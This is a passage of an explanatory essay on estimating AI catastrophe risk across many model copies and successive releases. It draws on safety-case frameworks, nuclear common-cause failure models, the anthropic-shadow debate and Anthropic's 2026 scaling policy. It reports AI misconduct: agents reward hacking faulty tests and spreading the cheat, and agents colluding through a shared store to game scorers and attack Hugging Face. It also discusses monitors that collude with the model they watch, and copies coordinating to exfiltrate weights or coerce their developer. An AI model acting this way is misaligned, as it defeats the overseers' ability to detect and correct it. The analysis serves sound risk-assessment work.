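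## One developer running a thousand copies of one model

In April 2026, Anthropic estimated risk by multiplying the chance that a model attempts something harmful by the chance that the attempt succeeds. But a company may run thousands or millions of copies of a model, each of which could make an attempt. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose a way to assess all the copies together, along with the software and people around them. They reject the independence formula from the first section.

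### The six steps of the framework

A safety case in this framework covers one deployment over a fixed period, and Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable limit on the risk of catastrophe. Their catastrophes start at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage, and include misuse by people, so the direct existential risk is probably much lower than the total. The developer works through six steps:

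1. Describe everything it plans to run, including models, other software and staff, and the setting in which it will run.
2. Replace "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as a model copying its weights off the company's servers.
3. Justify the assumptions that don't depend on how the AI behaves, for example that outsiders can't steal the weights.
4. Divide the whole into small subsystems, such as one copy of a model plus the software that monitors it.
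5. Estimate the chance that at least one subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome on its own.
6. Estimate the chance that several subsystems cause one together.

In the last two steps, the developer can argue that its models lack the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop them, that they are trustworthy, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for them. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in that order as models improve.

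### Success before detection

Clymer and colleagues object to using 1 − (1 − p)^n for the fifth step, where p is the risk from each of n subsystems, because the formula leaves out the developer's reaction. If one copy clearly tries to send its weights to an outside server and fails, the company will probably watch all similar copies more closely or switch them off. Later copies then have a smaller chance of success, or none.

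They call the company's reaction its response policy, and for simplicity they consider a strict one. Under it, as soon as the company catches a clear and competent catastrophe attempt, it takes all its AI systems offline until the safety case passes a new review. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the company catches one.

Suppose the copies make attempts one after another. Each attempt succeeds with probability s, the company catches it in time with probability c, and otherwise it fails unnoticed. For the catastrophe to come on the third attempt, the first two must both fail unnoticed, which gives a probability of (1 − s − c)^2 × s. Adding up the probabilities for the first attempt, the second, the third and so on gives

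s + (1 − s − c)s + (1 − s − c)^2 s + … = s / (s + c),

or P(success) / [P(success) + P(caught)]. There is also a quicker way to see this. Unnoticed failures change nothing, so the outcome depends on the first attempt that either succeeds or gets caught, and s / (s + c) is the chance that this attempt is a success.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 20% chance of getting caught, the risk is 0.1 / 20.1, or about 0.5%. The naive formula gives a much higher figure, 63% for 1,000 attempts, because it assumes that the company would catch about 200 attempts and carry on as before. Under the strict policy, the sequence lasts about five attempts on average and rarely goes beyond 20, so a million copies would be no more dangerous than a thousand.

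To estimate s and c, the company can build test tasks that imitate the best strategies available to a model, have the model attempt them, and count how often it succeeds and how often the monitors catch it. This takes many trials when s is small. Even if the model never succeeded in 3,000 trials, the company could be 95% confident only that s is below about 0.1%.

Clymer and colleagues point out that real attempts aren't independent, because a model that fails unnoticed may learn something about the monitors and do better next time. They suggest allowing the model a generous number of failed practice attempts before measuring its success rate. It is also optimistic to assume that a company would follow the strict policy, since taking every product offline is expensive and the company may prefer a smaller fix. Monitors can also miss every attempt of a certain kind, as happened with the gap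 that hid Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each of these problems could matter over 1,000 attempts.

| Assumption | Chance that an attempt succeeds before a shutdown |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts, strict policy | 0.5% |
| The chance of success rises to 1% after one unnoticed failure | 3.9% |
| Only one detection in ten leads to a shutdown | 4.8% |
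| There is a 10% chance that the monitors miss every attempt | 6.8% |
| The company never catches anything | 63% |

### Shared weights as a common cause

The calculation so far assumes that the copies try to cause a catastrophe. Because they share weights, they probably share any dangerous disposition, meaning a tendency to try to cause one when the opportunity arises.

 

The developer can therefore estimate the chance of such a disposition once for the model instead of separately for each copy. Suppose it is 2%. Every copy makes an attempt if the model has the disposition, and none does otherwise. When the attempts come one by one, the total risk is 2% × 0.5%, or about 0.01%.

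That result depends on the company having time to react between attempts. If all 1,000 copies act at once, a shutdown comes too late. The chance that at least one succeeds is then back to 63%, and the total risk is 2% × 63%, or about 1.3%. The model and its monitors are the same in both cases, but the risk is more than 100 times higher. Most real cases would fall somewhere in between:

| Copies that act before the company can respond | Risk if the model has the disposition | Total risk |
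|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.19% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.3% |

The total risk passes the example limit of 0.1% at just over 50 copies. Beyond that, better monitors barely help unless the company can also respond faster.

Shared weights are dangerous mainly because they make simultaneous attempts more likely. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that similar agents can respond in sync to the same information. Copies with the same aims might therefore all choose the same moment to act, without communicating. Sharing a disposition doesn't raise the risk by itself. If each copy instead had an independent 2% chance of being dangerous, about 20 of the 1,000 would be, and the total risk would be higher than with a shared disposition, at about 0.5% for attempts made one by one and 2% for simultaneous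 ones.

The 63% figure is also based on the assumption that each copy succeeds or fails independently. If success depends on whether a particular security hole exists, the copies will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that any succeeds could be as low as 0.1%. Cooperation between copies could instead raise the chance above 63%.

### What nuclear engineers do about shared failures

Nuclear engineers have modelled failures that share a common cause for more than 30 years. They begin by identifying groups of components that are likely to fail together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that the components in such a group are usually similar in things like manufacturer, maintenance and environment. A thousand copies of one AI model would easily count as such a group.

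The simplest method, the beta factor model, attributes a fraction β of each component's failures to a common cause and treats the rest as independent. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from an engineering software manual, explains that the common cause is assumed to disable every component in the group. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, each of which fails 1 time in 1,000, and β is 10%. Separate faults will disable both pumps about 1 time in 1.2 million, but the common cause will disable both 1 time in 10,000. Adding a third or fourth pump of the same type hardly helps, because the common cause would disable those too.

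The alpha factor model also covers failures of only part of a group. For a group of m components, let n_k be the number of recorded events in which exactly k components failed from the same cause. Then

α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

is the share of failure events that involve exactly k components. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, give an example for motor-driven pumps, in which about 1.1% of failure events in a pair disable both. The share depends on the cause. It is 1.5% for design faults, 1.9% for human error and 3.5% for problems in the environment, such as heat or debris.

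These estimates draw on a database of 405 common-cause events from 1997 to 2020, of which 69 were complete failures. The number of events per year fell from about 33 to about 3 over that period, and Ma and colleagues expect the shortage of new events to make future estimates harder. AI developers have no such database, but they could start one by counting minor misbehaviour, just as nuclear engineers count pump failures rather than meltdowns. Each time a company caught a copy breaking a rule, it would record how many other copies had broken the same rule for the same reason. These records would be useful only if catastrophe attempts cluster in the same way as minor offences. A model that behaves well until it has a good chance of causing a catastrophe would not show up in them.

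The nuclear models need some adjustment, because a plant loses all cooling only if every pump fails, whereas a single copy is enough to cause a catastrophe. They fit best where AI systems act as backups for one another, most obviously when one copy of a model monitors another. Ma and colleagues mention a close parallel in nuclear plants, where pieces of redundant software can fail together.

Suppose the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, and that if the model has the dangerous disposition, the monitor usually lets attempts pass. If this cuts the detection rate from 20% to 1%, the risk for attempts made one by one rises from 0.5% to 9.1%. Multiplying by the 2% chance that the model has the disposition gives a total risk of about 0.18%, some 18 times the earlier figure. Tests on a well-behaved version of the model would not reveal the problem, because the monitor does catch 20% of attempts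 in that version.

The same reasoning applies to any set of safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases, but if their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance that all ten fail is 10%. Buying a monitor from another company may help less than expected, since models from different developers can make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* therefore recommends measuring how similarly models behave instead of counting suppliers.

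### Risks that appear only in groups

Even if a developer tests every copy separately and finds that none can cause a catastrophe alone, the copies might still cause one together. If a task is beyond any single copy, s is zero and so is s / (s + c), however many copies there are. But a group could manage the task by dividing the work. Clymer and colleagues include a sixth step to address this possibility.

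They describe several things that many copies could do but one could not. Copies might launch cyberattacks at the same time to overwhelm the company's defences. If hospitals or power grids depend on the copies, the copies might threaten to stop working, which would leave the company facing serious harm whether it gave in or shut them down. They might also pool their knowledge, as human scientists do, to develop a weapon.

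Copies could act together because they had all been hiding the same aims since training, or they could start out harmless and change later. A malicious prompt can make one AI system pass the same prompt to others, and Clymer and colleagues think dangerous ideas could spread between systems in a similar way. Testing a few copies before release may reveal a disposition in the weights, since all the copies have it, but it can't reveal one that a copy later picks up from another copy's messages.

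Testing a thousand copies as a group is harder than testing one. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring how the quality of dangerous work improves as the group grows from 10 copies to 100 and then 1,000. They also suggest estimating how many illicit messages the copies could exchange before somebody noticed. Monitoring would need to cover every channel the copies can use to reach one another, including ones that nobody designed for communication.

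### How cheating spread in Vaid's experiments

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade getting around the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test anyway.

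When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. All the agents had the same weights, so the difference came from what they saw. In nuclear terms, the shared record was part of the environment, the kind of cause most likely to disable both pumps in Ma's example.

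Even without an example to copy, 33% of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this mostly to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be marked as accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

The success-before-detection formula assumes that catching one attempt makes later ones less likely to succeed, but in one experiment cheating spread even after it was detected. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat, perhaps because it showed them how. A company that catches an attempt may need to hide the method from other copies as well as stop the copy that used it.

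Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%. Warnings seem to work best early. In a separate team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

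The effect varied between models and may not last. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the 256-agent networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In another experiment, however, agents stayed in the same conversation and moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of the others.

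The study shows that testing single copies of a model can badly underestimate how often copies misbehave in a group. It doesn't show that a model willing to cheat on a test would join an attack on people, or that such an attack would spread at a similar rate. Cheating to pass a faulty programming test is a minor offence, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

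In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on tasks that required them to exploit flaws in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Some agents looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages in a shared software store. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

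About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. Most were trying to find out how the evaluation was scored so they could fool the scorer. Many identified the attack as outside their task, but very few held back, and none tried to alert a human.

METR identified 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined the attack, most within hours of the first breakthrough. These agents had already found the board and were mostly using it to cheat, so the figure doesn't describe copies in general. The 700 attackers were only a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI had launched, but most of the others never found the board and so had no chance to join.

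Together, the agents also achieved things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even over a long run. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the others. This is a larger version of the learning problem that Clymer and colleagues raised, because one copy's failed attempt can improve the chances of hundreds of others.

The company's response was also much weaker than the strict policy. Agents had already gained administrator access to the software store in June, and on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the vulnerability, and replaced the store, which erased the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again by another method. The fix had closed one route without changing the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes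 technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so the company's own chance of catching an attempt in time during that part of the incident was close to zero.

The incident makes the lower rows of the earlier table more plausible, because hundreds of copies acted together before their developer responded. It provides much less evidence about the 2% estimate of the chance that a model would attempt a catastrophe. The agents were trying to pass a test, and in at least one case an agent vetoed another's proposal to email a real researcher for access to data. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

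METR's investigation also had a common-cause problem. Its three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The same model ran roughly 5% of the agents in the incident. METR noticed no lies in the agents' analysis, but was not confident that it would have detected any.

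## A long series of model releases across the industry

By the time a company has used one model for a year without a catastrophe, it has usually released several more. Anthropic's February 2026 report lists 19 Claude models, from Claude 1, released in March 2023, to Claude Sonnet 4.6. That is more than six a year, and three companies at that pace would release another fifty models in under three years. Some of those would add little risk, because companies also release small, cheap models, and Anthropic considers many of its own too weak or too little used to pose much risk even if they were misaligned. But the strongest model in each generation adds a new risk to the total.

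### Three paths over fifty releases

Suppose that each of the next fifty frontier models has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, given that the earlier ones didn't. (The 1% is only for illustration.) The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

The total risk depends heavily on whether the risk per release rises or falls. If it starts at 1% and halves with each release, the risks (1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on) never add up to more than 2%. If it starts at only 0.01% but doubles every five releases because more capable systems can do more harm, it stays small for a long time, but later releases eventually account for most of the total.

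| Releases so far | Constant 1% | Starts at 1%, halves each time | Starts at 0.01%, doubles every five releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 25 | 22% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 40 | 33% | 2.0% | 16% |
| 50 | 39% | 2.0% | 51% |

On the growing path, the last five releases carry as much risk as the first 45 combined. The row for 25 releases is the most worrying. By then, the total risk on both the halving path and the growing path is about 2%, so people on either path would almost certainly have seen no catastrophe and could not tell which path they were on by counting safe releases. Over the next 25 releases, the halving path adds almost no risk, while the growing path has a nearly 50% chance of catastrophe.

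In Anthropic's formula from April 2026, the risk is the chance of an attempt times the chance that it succeeds. If each new model is twice as likely to succeed as the last, the chance of an attempt has to fall by three quarters at every release for the risk to halve. On the halving path, the risk would be about 2 in 10^17 by the fiftieth release. Ord's formula for flawed arguments suggests that it would level off much higher. A floor of 0.1% per release, for instance, would add nearly five percentage points to the 2% total.

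### A short dangerous period or a lasting one

Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether risk will fall over the coming centuries. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about one in six, but he thinks humanity could then bring the risk down and keep it low. This is the "time of perils" view, and the halving path is a small-scale version of it. David Thorstad doubts there is good evidence for such a fall, and his *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to show how much depends on whether it happens.

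In the simplest case, humanity faces the same risk r in every century. It then survives (1 − r)/r more centuries on average, which is 4 if r is 20% and 99 if r is 1%. Removing this century's risk completely adds one century in both cases, raising the 4 to 5 and the 99 to 100, so a high estimate of the risk doesn't make this century's safety work more valuable. A high estimate can even make safety work less valuable, since a safeguard that cut the risk by a tenth in every century would add about 11 centuries if r were 1%, but only about half a century if r were 20%.

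This conclusion reverses if we live in a "time of perils", when the risk is high now but will be low later. If the risk is 20% now and 0.01% per century afterwards, removing the present risk raises the expected length of the future from 8,000 centuries to 10,000.

If every release carries the same risk, making one release perfectly safe lowers the total risk over fifty releases by only about half a percentage point, so a developer should prefer safety methods that will also work on later models. If the risk halves with each release, making the first one safe cuts the total from 2% to 1%.

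Risk falls this steeply in an economic growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. A commenter on the forum version of Thorstad's paper thinks the result comes mainly from two assumptions, that safety research reduces risk exponentially and that it does so fast enough. Anyone who expects the halving path has to assume something like both.

Early safe systems could themselves reduce the risk from later ones by doing safety research, finding security holes or monitoring their successors. Suppose the first of fifty systems has a 5% risk of causing an existential catastrophe but, if all goes well, reduces the risk from each of the other 49 from 1% to 0.1%. The total risk is then 9.5%, compared with 39% for fifty releases at 1% each. On these numbers, a developer could reasonably argue for releasing a system five times as dangerous as the average.

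This argument holds only against the alternatives it considers. If another year of work would reduce the first system's risk from 5% to 1% without weakening the protection, the total would fall to 5.7%, so waiting would be better unless the delay brought other dangers. The argument also requires that the 49 later releases would happen anyway, which depends partly on competitors, and that the first system does its protective work well. Subtly bad safety research could leave the risk from each later release at 1%, or raise it.

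### What a hundred safe releases would prove

If every release has the same risk p, the chance of seeing n safe releases in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with such a record. The�solution is p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials with no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

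A hundred safe releases therefore exclude only catastrophe rates above about 3% per release. At a rate of 3%, the next fifty releases would have a 78% chance of including a catastrophe. The 19 Claude models alone exclude only rates above about 15%. The industry would need about 30,000 safe releases to exclude a risk above 1 in 10,000 per release. The true risk could be far lower, but showing that would require evidence other than the number of safe releases.

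Software engineers met this problem long before modern AI. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone can conclude when a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer with no earlier beliefs about its failure rate, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If a tester starts from ignorance, a program that has run without failure for some time has an even chance of running that long again. Standards for critical aircraft systems required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The tester would need to see a billion hours of perfect running, or about 114,000 years, to give the program an even chance of another billion. Testers can manage perhaps a thousand hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that anyone who wants an even chance of a million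 hours after a thousand-hour test must essentially have believed, before the test began, that the program would run that long.

Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because engineers find and remove the frequent faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In one command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In a separate set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Ladkin (2005) notes that Ricky Butler and George Finelli found the same limit in 1993 using conventional statistics, and that testers can't get around it by testing "smarter".

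An AI model may get much more use than this. A million copies running for a thousand hours each would total a billion hours. That is useful evidence about faults that appear in ordinary use, but Littlewood and Strigini's calculation requires the tests to be representative of the conditions that matter. Ordinary users rarely give a model a realistic chance to seize power, and because the copies share weights, they all test one set of dispositions. If a model would behave well until it could succeed in seizing power, a billion hours of ordinary use may include no relevant tests.

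Littlewood and Strigini also considered a company whose development method has produced n good products out of n. For someone who starts out knowing nothing about the method's success rate, the chance that the next product is also good is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is about 95% after 19 successes and about 99% after 100. These figures are probably too pessimistic for AI catastrophes, because the same formula gives the very first product a 50% chance of failing, and nobody thought that about Claude 1. But someone who starts with a much lower estimate of that risk gets most of their confidence from that estimate and very little from the releases. Littlewood and Strigini accept strong prior beliefs if they have a scientific foundation, and AI developers lack one.

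### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Engineers sometimes get round the limits of testing by changing a trusted design only slightly. Anthropic's February report contains an argument of this kind. Opus 4.5 had been in wide use, including for fairly high-stakes work, and researchers inside and outside the company had looked for dangerous goals in it without finding any. Opus 4.6 was similar in training and ability. Anthropic therefore thought it very unlikely to be dramatically worse, and thought its tests would probably have caught a slight change. The company drew three kinds of reassurance from the comparison:

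- Opus 4.5 was bad at scheming subtly even when testers tried to make it scheme, so a slightly stronger model probably couldn't fool all the tests.
- Earlier models had behaved in much the same way before and after release. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for instance, sometimes wrote code that would pass a particular test without solving the problem, and this had already shown up in testing.
- Anthropic used Opus 4.5 and older models to run and score some of the tests on Opus 4.6, and their good record was a reason to trust the scores.

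The argument is reasonable for a single small step, and some measurements support it. On one set of mathematics problems, both models could solve about half of those that take a person 3.3 minutes, without writing out any reasoning. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that similar products can differ in some important way nobody has seen before, and that software engineers have no convincing measure of similarity. Anthropic saw a sign of this problem when Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at carrying out a suspicious side task, as instructed, without attracting attention. The company called this concerning but not serious enough to undermine its conclusions. However, the first point in the list depends on this ability, so the two models differed in the respect that matters most to the argument.

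Littlewood and Strigini also require each version to stay in use long enough to build a convincing record before its replacement arrives. Opus 4.5 had been out for less than three months. The record must also be complete, and in February Anthropic did not yet know about the January incident with an early version of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic says that this form of argument cannot show in advance that all its future models will be safe, because the argument depends on experience with a similar model that is not dramatically less capable. It also says that someone could poison the training data and change a model's goals without changing its abilities. Claude Mythos Preview, which came two months later, was too large a jump in capability for the argument to apply.

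A long series of releases can be risky even if each model differs only slightly from the last. If each new model has a 99% chance of keeping the good properties of its predecessor, the chance that all fifty do is only about 61%, the same as on the constant path. Small increases in risk can also compound unnoticed. On the growing path, each release is only about 15% more dangerous than the one before, but after fifty steps the risk per release is about a thousand times as high. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor might never see a reason to stop, so it should also compare new models with much older ones.

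### The first system that could take over

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that a series of harmless releases provides little evidence about the first system able to take over. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into two periods. "Before", no system is powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist correction. "After", at least one system could if it preferred to. Developers have to make AI safe Before, and its good behaviour then has to carry over to After, although nobody can thoroughly test it in those conditions. Developers can correct a mistake that shows up Before, but nobody would survive to correct one that shows up After, so they get only one try at the first system able to take over.

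Littlewood and Strigini's work gives this view some support. They say that engineers can't use their statistical methods to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, and that even the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others. AI adds a further difficulty, because a misaligned system may behave well until it notices that its environment has changed.

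Suppose there is a 50% probability that current training methods produce misaligned models, and that twenty releases have gone by without any sign of it. If misaligned models never reveal themselves, the probability is still 50%. If each had a 10% chance of doing so, the probability falls to about 11%, and with a 30% chance it falls below 0.1%. The value of an uneventful record therefore depends almost entirely on how likely misaligned models are to reveal themselves before they become dangerous, which is what the disagreement is about. Anthropic thinks they would reveal themselves. In its February report, it accepts that a model could decide never to risk getting caught, but calls it very unlikely that models would reach this point without earlier failures that exposed the problem.

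In a post quoted in a comment on *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method for training models on human feedback, replies that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims: that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before it. The second doesn't follow from the first, and Christiano expects researchers to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". Similarly, a surgeon's first operation on a living patient is a first critical try, but practice on models and cadavers makes it safer. Christiano still considers the risk substantial. According to If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, he estimated in 2023 that there was a 20% chance of most humans dying within ten years of AI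 becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

A reply quoted in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts that Before and After are different but asks whether they differ in ways that matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. This seems right as far as it goes. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reason to distrust the record of earlier releases, but to show that the critical system will fail, they need a separate argument that good behaviour is unlikely to carry over. A review in Lawfare similarly complains that the book leaves three questions open, including how difficult alignment is and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

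People who expect gradual change think there may be no sharp line between Before and After, because a system's chance of taking over will rise by degrees as models improve, while people use the earlier models to strengthen their defences. Suppose an attempted takeover has a 0.1% chance of success in the first generation of models, 1% in the second, 10% in the third and 50% in the fourth. A misaligned first-generation model might try despite the low odds if it expected its developer to replace it with a model that had different aims. If the first three generations all tried, there would be an 89% chance that all three failed, which would give very clear warnings before the fourth, and an 11% chance that one succeeded.

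Evidence from 2026 supports the gradualists on one point. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did not wait for a better moment, so current systems can evidently misbehave openly and clumsily. But a warning only helps if people respond to it properly, and OpenAI's first fix didn't stop the agents. Later systems may also be less clumsy, since newer Claude models more often suspect that they are being tested.

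If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the risk is concentrated rather than spread over fifty releases. It could be close to zero for the first 30 and 39% for the next. The total would match the constant path's, but the first 30 releases would give no evidence of the danger, and a rule like "stop if anything goes wrong" would take effect too late.

### The anthropic shadow

A record of past safety may also mislead for the reason that came up with vacuum decay, which is that only survivors can check the record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this biases estimates of natural risks, and people sometimes extend the idea to technology. ("Anthropic" here comes from the Greek word for human and has nothing to do with the company.)

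Ćirković and colleagues' main example is a supervolcano. Suppose that a huge eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 planets with people, and only 1 in 11 of them has had an eruption, although the true chance was 1 in 2. They say that survivors who use their own history will underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. For events that nobody survives, they conclude that historical estimates deserve no confidence.

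Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it leaves out relevant evidence. Survivors do tend to find few eruptions in their past, but their survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel out. The observed frequency is therefore a fair estimate, provided the record is long enough.

The same applies to a series of releases. If each release has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone in 1,000 worlds and a 10% chance in another 1,000, then after twenty releases people are still alive in about 980 of the safer worlds and 122 of the more dangerous ones. A survivor who initially thought both kinds of world equally likely should now put the chance of being in a dangerous one at 11%. Someone who didn't count their own survival as evidence would stay at 50%.

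Thomas tests this by imagining a Martian who watches Earth. The Martian would be alive whatever happened here, so no anthropic shadow affects her, and she can treat Earth's survival as ordinary evidence that the risk is low. A human who knows the same facts has no good reason to reach a different conclusion. Thomas thinks that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on what else they could have seen, so it doesn't matter that the human couldn't have seen a fatal event.

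The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* illustrates the point with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger, survives, and must play again. Players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance. The choice would not matter if surviving the first round gave no evidence about which gun they had picked. One commenter defended the anthropic shadow by arguing that people only see histories in which they survived, but later added a note withdrawing the argument.

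According to the post, the shadow argument can work if there are a great many inhabited planets and people reason as though they were picked at random from observers at the same point in their planet's history. It is hard to justify choosing exactly that group, or to say what "the same point" would mean for aliens. The post expresses extreme uncertainty, but the gun example seems decisive for practical purposes, since a developer wants to know which choices lead to survival.

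None of this makes past survival strong evidence about AI. A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* concedes that the shadow is a weak argument in the case of asteroids and supervolcanoes, but still warns against taking much comfort about new kinds of catastrophe from having survived those. That warning is sound even without the shadow, because surviving asteroids is little help in judging a new technology. The same may be true of using our survival of twenty weak AI systems to judge a strong one.

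Near misses are more informative than survival alone, and the people who live through them can count them. Suppose that nine out of ten serious attempts by AI systems to cause a catastrophe would fail, and that a hundred releases pass without an attempt. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 3% per release for attempts and about 0.3% for catastrophes, a tenth of the bound from survival alone. A developer could use the lower figure only if it were confident that somebody would have noticed any attempts, and that the next system would be no more likely to succeed than the earlier ones.

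## Anthropic's 2026 policy on the risk one company adds

A company that thinks its next model is too dangerous can hold it back, but its competitors can still release theirs. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy largely because of this problem. It dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what others did, and began to consider how much difference its restraint would make.

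### What changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The early versions of Anthropic's policy set capability levels and the safeguards required at each level. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". This implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

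Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February. It drops the implied promise to pause and separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it will promote the industry-wide recommendations but can't commit to following them alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and the company still listed it as current on 2 December.

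Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations for developers differ most for the most capable systems. For AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security good enough to stop most state-level thieves. Anthropic doesn't promise that level of security itself. It plans to fund ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models for misalignment, and publish the findings.

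Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, in which each developer's sensible choice leads to a result bad for everyone. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund report another reason, that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean costly safeguards or a pause.

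The old promise also had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. The main change is therefore that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead, instead of starting from strong future safeguards that it could weaken if competitors were lax.

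Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. On balance, they still prefer the change to a promise that the company probably wouldn't keep. But even a doubtful promise has some value, because breaking it is embarrassing. They acknowledge that the change gives this up, and note that a report admitting to high risk would attract less attention than a pause.

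### When Anthropic would still wait

Anthropic has kept some commitments that depend on its competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
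- If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

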